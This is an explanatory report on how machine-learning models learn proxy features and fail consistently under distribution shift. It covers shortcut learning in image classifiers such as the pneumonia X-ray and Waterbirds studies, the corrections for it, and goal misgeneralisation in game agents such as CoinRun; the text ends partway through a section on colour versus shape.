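# When learned concepts fail in consistent ways under new conditions

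## Concepts, proxies and two kinds of error

A machine-learning system learns a task from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. To build one that tells cups from bowls, engineers collect photographs, label each one, and let a computer adjust a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels. The adjusted function is a *model*, and a model that sorts things into categories is a *classifier*. Examples never cover every case, and a model can match all of them by responding to something its makers did not have in mind. When conditions change, such a model fails consistently, making the same mistake whenever the same kind of case appears. Researchers have found this in image classifiers, game-playing agents and large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

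### An invented classifier

Suppose an online shop wants software to sort its product photographs into cups and bowls. The staff have ten thousand labelled photographs from the current catalogue, in which every cup happens to be blue and every bowl white. They train a classifier on most of the photographs, test it on the rest, and find no mistakes.

The classifier now has a concept of a cup. In this report, a *concept* is whatever a model has learned that makes it treat some inputs alike. It may be a class label, as it is here, a goal that an agent pursues, or a pattern in the numbers inside a network. The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to, which is not limited to the training photographs. The classifier will label a blue bowl or a blue hat as either a cup or something else, even though neither was in the catalogue.

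The staff wanted the classifier to respond to shape, so shape is the *intended feature*. Colour is a *proxy feature*, which is correlated with the intended one in training but may not be later. Many papers call these "core" and "spurious" features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) define the two terms using probabilities in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. A feature is core if its distribution among things with a given label is the same in training and later use, and spurious if that distribution changes. Shape is core here because cups will have the same shapes next year, but their colours may change, which would make colour spurious.

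Next season the shop brings in white cups and blue bowls. This is a *distribution shift*, a change between the situations a model was trained on and the ones it is now used in. The new situations are *out-of-distribution*. A blue cup under strange lighting may be unfamiliar, but its shape and colour still point to the same label. A white cup, by contrast, is a *distinguishing situation*, because the intended feature and the proxy point to different labels.

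### Several functions, one set of examples

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual account of how a model learns one concept rather than another. Training begins with a large family of functions, each fixed by a setting of adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. A scoring rule measures how well a function does on the training data, and the training procedure looks for a setting that scores well. It can pick the wrong one whenever two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but disagree on later data. In the shop, a function that reads shape and a function that reads colour both label every catalogue photograph correctly, so they get the same score.

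Something else has to. Shah and colleagues name two things: chance, for instance in the random values from which the parameters start, and *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. No learner can do without such a tendency, since examples alone never settle what to do with a new case. As *Solomonoff induction* (2026) puts the general point, every learning method must have restrictive inductive biases, deep neural networks included. (When the learned concept is a goal, and the model competently pursues the wrong one despite correct feedback in training, researchers speak of *goal misgeneralisation*, as opposed to a *capability failure*, where the model can no longer do what the task needs.)

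In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that dataset: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new images with the same layout, so the network's high accuracy on those images did not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and object, accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because the network had learned to classify by position. A convolutional network could not have learned this rule, because its design makes it largely insensitive to where an object sits, so changing the architecture alone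 would have changed the concept. The simple network did apply its rule to new images, but the rule used position instead of shape. Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as failures "to generalise in the intended direction".

Which rule a model learns can depend as much on chance as on design. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A stricter rule also requires proper nesting, which means that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of that kind. The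 researchers then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. Sixty-six models rejected none of these strings, exactly as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to what the nesting rule requires.

Part of that spread came from the models' design. Of the 66 pure counters, 61 had a single layer and none had two. But among models with identical settings, changing only the random starting values, or only the order of the training examples, could move the score by more than 90 points. On the new strings, 18 of the single-layer models accepted anything that began with an opening bracket, a rule that would have got about a quarter of the training strings wrong. They cannot have relied on that rule alone in training, so even a close study of their answers on familiar inputs would have missed it.

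Larger systems have the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of five gives the same growth as a β of 0.4 with a D of ten, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. Forecasts that fit those counts identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

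The same researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy was nearly identical, at 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Any two classifiers disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a test set that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The ObjectNet comparison is imperfect because ObjectNet is also harder, and less accurate classifiers have more room to disagree. On ordinary images from the same object classes as ObjectNet, the disagreement was 25%, so most of the gap remains.

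### Two classifiers at 80%

Return to the shop. Suppose 20% of the new season's photographs show white cups or blue bowls, and the staff compare two classifiers. One reads shape, but noisily: on any photograph, each attempt has a 20% chance of coming out wrong, whatever happened on the attempts before. The other reads colour, perfectly. Both are right on 80% of the new photographs. The noisy classifier makes *random errors*, which vary from one attempt to the next. The colour classifier makes *systematic errors*, which recur in the same direction on the same kind of input. (Statisticians measure the two as variance and bias, a use of "bias" separate from the one in "inductive bias".)

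Suppose each classifier labels every photograph five times and the majority label is used. The noisy classifier gets a photograph right if at least three of its labels are right. The chances of exactly three, four and five correct labels are 0.2048, 0.4096 and 0.3277, which add up to about 0.94. With nine labels, the chance of a correct majority is about 0.98. The colour classifier gives the same label every time, so voting doesn't change its results.

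| | One attempt, all new photographs | Majority of five, all new photographs | Majority of five, white cups and blue bowls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy shape classifier | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Colour classifier | 80% | 80% | 0% |

The French mathematician Condorcet used the arithmetic behind the top row in 1785 to argue for juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists what his theorem assumes: a choice between two options, a majority vote, and voters who are competent and err independently of each other. The colour classifier completely violates the independence assumption. On white cups it also violates the competence assumption, since it is never right about them.

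An average hides these differences. The colour classifier's 80% combines 100% on four fifths of the photographs with 0% on the rest, so it depends on the shop's stock as well as the classifier. If white cups and blue bowls came to fill half the catalogue, the figure would drop to 50%, while the noisy classifier would stay at 80%. On last season's photographs, the colour classifier scores 100% and the noisy one 80%, so a manager using the usual test would choose the colour classifier. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes this problem in practice, with models that rely on image textures, rare words or clinical rules of thumb and have high average accuracy but unacceptable accuracy for some subgroups. However, anyone who knows the colour classifier's proxy can predict each of its mistakes, which nobody can do for the noisy classifier.

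### Asking again

Repetition helps real systems when their errors vary between attempts. Sampling a language model several times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the gain to low correlation between the errors, with different attempts going wrong at different steps. If the errors were fully correlated, repetition would not improve accuracy.

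Most real errors lie between the two classifiers in the table. If a model gets a two-option question right on 40% of attempts, a majority vote of five attempts will be right only 32% of the time. More votes lower this further, because they make the majority more likely to match the model's most common answer, which is wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens to two small language models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because the chance of a right answer rose a great deal on a few questions. Both models were weak at this test, which has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. A better model's most common answer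 is wrong on fewer questions.

A model's remaining errors can become more alike as it becomes more accurate. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning, eight attempts per question, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question agreed. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's wrong answers agreed 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it, and agreement rose in all ten comparisons across five tests. Reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded, from 37% to 14% on average.

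Asking several different models can fail for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### When more training data helps

If the shop's staff add another hundred thousand photographs from the old catalogue, they change nothing, because colour and shape agree in every one. A little mathematics shows what would help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat an ideal learner as one that looks for the shortest description of its data. A rule *p* then has the cost

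L(*p*) + N · D(*p*)

where L(*p*) is the number of bits it takes to state the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With little data the first term dominates and the simple rule wins. The learner moves from colour to shape once N exceeds

(L(shape) − L(colour)) / (D(colour) − D(shape)).

Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to state, and a small proportion of white cups in the training set makes the colour rule take 0.1 more bits per photograph. The switch then happens at 10,000 photographs. If the training set has no white cups or blue bowls, the two rules predict equally well, so the denominator is zero and no amount of data causes the switch.

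Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits with an added colour that only partly matched the label. In their experiments, the dataset sizes at which real networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal learner switches abruptly. The test also used features that separate cleanly, which is rarely the case in ordinary photographs.

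A few distinguishing examples may still be too few, because a network can memorise them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that a trained network uses one shared rule for the examples that fit the proxy but fits each exception individually. Slightly changing the input flips the network's answers far more often on the exceptions than on the other examples. Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions and give them more weight in training, and accuracy on the worst-performing group in a standard set of bird photographs rose from 57.3% to 80.8%.

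More data can even do harm if the proxy carries information that the intended feature lacks. In another experiment, Marty and colleagues added small watermarks to the digits. The watermarks were hard to learn but predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. The networks relied on shape at moderate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks as the data grew. D'Amour and colleagues cite a similar case in medicine, a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink recorded a doctor's opinion, which may have rested on things no photograph shows, so using it made sense within the training data, but a new patient's lesion has not been marked yet.

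## Image classifiers that learned the background

Real datasets contain coincidences just as misleading as the invented example of the shop's blue cups. Researchers found one of the best-documented cases in chest X-rays and deliberately built another from photographs of birds.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai, or both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. They scored each network by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect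 ranking gives 1.

The network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the higher figure came from a difference in how common pneumonia was at the two sources. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays from the NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient for pneumonia risk gets an AUC of 0.861.

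Pooling the data had mostly taught the combined network to tell the hospitals apart, which is useless within a single hospital, so the network lost its advantage there. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's, close to the scores of networks trained on only one hospital's data (0.802 and 0.750).

A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Even within Mount Sinai, a network separated inpatient X-rays from emergency ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients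 (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves.

To test their explanation, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but they divided the cases between the two sources in different ways.

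| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on familiar hospitals as the rates grew further apart, but they did not improve in Indiana. Their performance there appeared to decline, though this is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The gap between the two columns is still statistically significant in all four unequal sets.

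Testing a network on data from other hospitals would not expose some proxies. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, and it might do well at every hospital because such tubes are used everywhere. It would still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

### Waterbirds

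Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which they controlled how often each type of bird appeared on each background. They placed birds from one collection of photographs on backgrounds from another, and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

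The network classified every training image correctly. On new images with the same mix of backgrounds, it was right 97.3% of the time overall, but only 60.0% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Those two figures and the group sizes limit what the accuracies on the other three combinations can be.

| Bird and background | Approximate share of images | Accuracy on new images |
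|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | at least about 97% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | at least about 90% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | at least 60% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | at least 60% |
| All images | 100% | 97.3% |

The 60.0% accuracy must be for one of the two mismatched groups, because that many errors in either of the large groups would have lowered the average far below 97.3%.

Sagawa and colleagues repeated the ordinary training in two ways that kept the network from memorising individual images. Accuracy in the worst group fell from 60% to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and to 6.7% with a short training run, while average accuracy was still 95.7% and 93.8%. An accuracy of 60% on a choice between two labels could reflect confusion, but a network that is wrong 93% of the time is responding to something, most likely the background. Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds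 by about three to one, which would also push doubtful waterbirds towards the wrong label. In the original run, memorising the exceptions had probably hidden part of the problem.

### Why training favours the proxy

Geirhos and colleagues, who ran the experiment with stars and moons, call this *shortcut learning*, meaning that a model learns a rule that works well on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. Others call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Game-playing agents have the same problem, except that they learn goals rather than labels.

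A small calculation shows how a shortcut can hinder learning of the intended feature. Barsbey and colleagues write an input as x = (xᶜ, xˢ), where xᶜ is the core part (here the bird) and xˢ is the spurious part (here the background). Suppose 95 of 100 training images have a matching background. If the network gives an image's correct label a probability *p*, a common measure of its error, or *loss*, on that image is −ln *p*. An untrained network gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is 0.69.

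Now let the network learn the background and nothing else. The best it can do is to trust the background 95% of the time, which gives *p* = 0.95 on the 95 matching images and *p* = 0.05 on the five exceptions. The average loss is then

(95 × 0.051 + 5 × 3.00) / 100 ≈ 0.20

so the background alone has removed about 70% of the loss. The effect on later learning is larger still. With this loss, each image pushes the network towards the correct label with a strength of 1 − *p*. At the start, the 100 images together push it to use the bird's shape with a strength of 100 × 0.5 = 50. Once it has learned the background, the total is 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5, about a fifth as much. Half of that comes from the five exceptions, and if the network memorises those, most of their push disappears as well. With no exceptions at all, the network could become 99.9% confident from the background alone, leaving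 a total push of 0.1.

The same arithmetic would favor the bird's shape if the network learned the shape first. When the network learns the background first, it is usually because the background is easier to extract. Researchers call this tendency to learn easier features first *simplicity bias*. It is an inductive bias that fits the account by Marty and colleagues, in which a learner prefers the rule with the shorter description.

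*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) provides a rough comparison. Delzer and Bender built several small datasets in which the proxy matched the label in 98% of images, and trained the same type of network on each. In the simplest dataset, the network had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the proxy was the brightness of the background. The network almost entirely ignored the squares. It classified all 800 training images correctly, but on a test set with groups of equal size it scored 51.1% overall and only 1.8% in the worst group.

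Worst-group accuracy was higher when the proxy was more complicated. It was 7.3% when the proxy was the opacity of a watermark, 9.2% when it was the colour tint of a hospital's tissue slides, and 38.2% when it was the sex of a person whose hair colour the network had to classify. The proxies' complexity may not explain all of the difference, because the intended features also differed in difficulty, and blond hair is fairly easy to see.

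### Whether the intended feature is still there

A network seems to retain substantial information about birds even when learning the background removes most of the pressure to learn about them. The main evidence comes from retraining only the network's last layer.

The earlier layers of an image classifier of this kind turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a score for each label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson left the earlier layers as ordinary training had made them and retrained the last layer on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the bird. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) states the method's assumption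 that ordinary training already extracts the features well and only their weights need changing. Retraining the last layer could not make the classifier recognize the bird if the features held no information about it.

The method matched the best corrections of its time on standard tests. In a later comparison in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, a version that used no background labels still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues also applied the method to large networks trained on ImageNet, a big collection of everyday photographs. Minutes of training on a single graphics processor reduced the networks' reliance on backgrounds and textures.

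In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much of a network's reliance on the background lies in its last layer. They trained pairs of networks that shared some of their layers. In each pair, one network learned from clean images, where the background doesn't predict the kind of bird, and the other learned from skewed images, where it nearly always does. Both started from the same weights and saw the same birds in the same order, so only the backgrounds differed.

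The researchers measured two effects separately. To measure *encoding* of the spurious feature, they trained the later layers on skewed images, once on top of earlier layers trained on skewed images and once on top of earlier layers trained on clean ones. The difference in error shows how much the earlier layers bias the rest of the network towards the background. To measure *forgetting* of the core feature, they made the same comparison with later layers trained on clean images. Any extra error then occurs because the earlier layers no longer provide some information about the bird in usable form.

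Across four network designs and three datasets, no single block of layers accounted for the shortcut. Encoding occurred mainly in the earlier layers and forgetting in the later ones. On Waterbirds, the last layer contributed less than 1% of the encoding but between 67% and 80% of the forgetting. In ResNet-18, a common design, training on skewed images raised the error on clean test images from 2.1% to 18.2%. Training the last layer on clean images and the earlier layers on skewed ones gave an error of roughly 7.5%, which removed about two thirds of the increase.

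"Forgetting" is an odd word for what happens in a last layer, which can only ignore a feature that the earlier layers supply. On these figures, the network has most of what it needs to recognise the bird but does not use it, while a smaller part is missing or too tangled for a single layer to read. (Whether such a network has a wrong concept of a waterbird or merely a different one is a separate question.)

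One reason for caution is that these networks were trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, and much of their information about birds may have come from ImageNet. When Delzer and Bender started from random weights instead, last-layer retraining often helped little. On the squares, it raised average accuracy across the groups only from 51.1% to 52.1%.

The retraining set had just eight images per group, all of which had already been used to train the network. The network classified nearly all of them correctly before retraining began, so there was little loss left to reduce. A dataset of microscope images of ovarian follicles had 93 images per group for retraining. The intended feature was the number of cell layers around the follicle, and the proxy was the follicle's size. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, so a network can learn a usable intended feature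 alongside a shortcut without pretraining on ImageNet. The follicle data contained far more exceptions to learn from, though, at about 18% of the images.

### What the corrections need to know

The simplest correction is to make rare groups count for more. Sagawa and colleagues tried sampling all four combinations of bird and background equally often. They also tried *group DRO*, short for distributionally robust optimisation, which replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

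minimise over θ: max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

Neither correction can do much once a network has memorised its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, group DRO scored 41.1% in the worst group, the same as ordinary training. A strong penalty on large weights prevents the memorising, and with it group DRO scored 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Both corrections require someone to label the background, or other proxy, in every training image.

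Later methods need fewer labels. *Just Train Twice* trains one network, treats the examples it gets wrong as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second. MARLA, a recent method, starts with a trained network and looks for the feature directions along which the examples that the network handles badly vary most. It then corrects the network's scores along those directions only.

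| Correction | What someone must label | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Bird only | 63.7% to 69.1% |
| Sampling groups equally | Background of every training image | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Background of every training image | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining, run without background labels | Bird only | 89.0% |
| Just Train Twice, tuned with background labels | Background of the images used to choose settings | 86.7% |
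| Just Train Twice, tuned without them | Bird only | 71.2% |
| MARLA | Bird only | 90.1% |

Kirichenko and colleagues designed last-layer retraining to use a small set of images balanced by background, which requires some background labels, but the run that scored 89.0% used none. The figures for sampling and group DRO come from Sagawa and colleagues, and those for the other corrections come from *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, so small differences mean little. The two results for Just Train Twice also come from different teams, but the 15-point gap between them suggests that a method can train without proxy labels and still depend on them for choosing its settings.

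Labels help only the groups that someone listed. The same paper proves that, when a group is missing from the list, group DRO can do worse on it than ordinary training. MARLA does not need the list, but it does need examples of the failure in its data, and it cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never encoded. It can also reduce accuracy elsewhere. On a large set of chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%.

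Other approaches also try to work without labels for the proxy. Barsbey and colleagues found that a large learning rate, which means bigger adjustments at each training step, made networks less reliant on spurious features across many datasets and network designs. They attribute the effect partly to confident mistakes on the exceptions, which have the largest effect in the calculation above. Selecting a better training set is less dependable. Dharmasiri and colleagues picked smaller training sets using five different scores of how difficult or unusual an image is. Some of these sets had a weaker link between proxy and label, but the networks trained on them did not reliably do better on the worst group.

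When exceptions are scarce, even finding them is hard. Delzer and Bender tried to label the groups automatically by making heat maps of the image regions that drove each decision and clustering them. This worked well for the squares but produced no usable labels for four of their nine datasets. On the portraits, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of the person's sex. Choosing settings was also unreliable because only two images from each rare group were available for it.

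The most consistent method in their comparison, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, came first on six of the nine datasets and raised average accuracy across the groups on the squares from 51.1% to 94.5%. An image generator alters each picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the object has changed. If only the background has changed, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label. The method therefore creates exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background. Earlier work by Bender and colleagues found that it helped even when the training data had no such exceptions, where reweighting can't help because there are none to give more weight. The method doesn't need labels for the proxy, but it needs a teacher who already has the intended concept. In these experiments the teacher was a second network, which Delzer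 and Bender had trained on balanced data that they didn't give the other methods.

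## Game agents that ignored the coin

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, but a game-playing agent makes hundreds of choices in a row, so a proxy can lead it to a particular place. Researchers usually train such agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the game awards points, called the *reward*, for certain outcomes, and the training procedure adjusts a network so that actions leading to more points become more likely. Even if the designers award points for exactly the right thing, an agent can earn them by pursuing something else that happens to coincide with it.

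*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. A revised version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), called this failure goal misgeneralization, the name most researchers now use.

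### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with only the pixels on the screen as input. In every level the coin was at the far right, next to the end wall.

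For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random spot within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They found the same behaviour across ten random seeds. Their conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguish this from a capability failure, in which changing the contrast of the agent's images stops its skills from transferring. The slides describe goal misgeneralisation as "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal".

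An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so, as a baseline, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Their trained agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicted, even when no training level had a misplaced coin. The coin therefore seems to have had some influence on the agent, but not enough to make the agent go and get it.

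In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different baseline. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that randomly chose to move right, jump right or move down and right got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, chance can't explain the gap, but the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which may account for all of it. In one recorded level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

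Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. In Waterbirds, the network still relied on backgrounds when 5% of the training images were mismatched, possibly because 5% of that small dataset is only about 240 images, few enough to memorise.

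### A corner, a colour and a key

In the first maze experiment, the agent was a mouse and the reward was a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner probably remained a good strategy for most of those region sizes, since the agent needed only a short detour to reach cheese a few squares away.

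A later study suggests that at least one of these agents did not simply ignore the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network from the same team, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In tests on about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner forked, the network reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby.

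The researchers also found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that tracked the cheese's position. Changing a single number in one channel often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. The network had learned to find both the cheese and the corner, and the maze's layout affected which one the agent moved toward.

In the second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, so position was no longer a clue. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. In the 2021 version, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. The training levels did not show whether the designers cared about colour or shape, so an agent that follows colour has failed only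 if they wanted it to follow shape.

In the *keys and chests* task, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. An agent with *k* keys in a maze with *c* chests can open at most

min(*k*, *c*)

of them. In a training maze with, say, four keys and eight chests, every key makes another reward possible. In a test maze with eight keys and four chests, the last four keys are worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

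Collecting spare keys also delayed the agent's rewards. Training multiplied the value of a reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a 100-step detour lowered the value of opening a chest by about 10%. The agent had learned to pursue a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar result in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that had to cross a ladder to get a key stayed on the top rung indefinitely. That agent's reward came from a learned model that wrongly gave points for being on the ladder, whereas the keys and chests agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

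### Right, or to the wall?

In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" could mean at least two things, because the end is always on the right and always has a wall. To tell these meanings apart, the researchers looked at two parts of the agent. The *actor* chooses each move, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. If the actor had learned to go to the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's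 estimate was highest just before the wall.

The actor had therefore learned "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "get to the wall". The two never conflicted in training, because moving right always brought the agent nearer to the wall. An actor trained by a critic that correctly valued the coin could still learn to run right if the coin was always at the wall during training, so fixing an agent's estimates of reward may not fix its behavior.

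### When to expect a proxy goal

Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves and can no longer play competently when conditions change. There must also be a proxy that is correlated with the intended goal in training but not under the new conditions.

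Both conditions are easy to meet, because most real tasks need varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Varied training is also the usual remedy for poor generalisation, but it didn't prevent this failure because CoinRun's 100,000 levels varied in their platforms and enemies and never in the position of the coin. The agent therefore learned how to move around without learning where to go.

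The preconditions do not guarantee a failure, because the agent might still learn the intended goal. The researchers expect inductive bias to decide most cases, and they give two main reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn:

- It may use simpler features, or features that the network's design favours. Moving right takes less computation than finding a coin on the screen.
- It may be denser, meaning that the agent meets it more often. An agent that wanders through a maze full of chests picks up keys long before it has learned what they are for.

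The 2021 version adds that the true reward may be hard to predict without the proxy, in which case a larger network may be less likely to fail. The experiments are consistent with these reasons but do not test them separately, because nobody varied how simple or dense a proxy was while holding everything else fixed. The reasons also do not explain why an agent would favour colour over shape.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

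Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for that explanation by training more than 1,000 agents. They first found a problem with the original test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, and in a sample of 100 levels, this completely erased the line in about half of them and the gem in about 20%. Some of the agent's apparent preference for yellow may have been a preference for the object it could detect.

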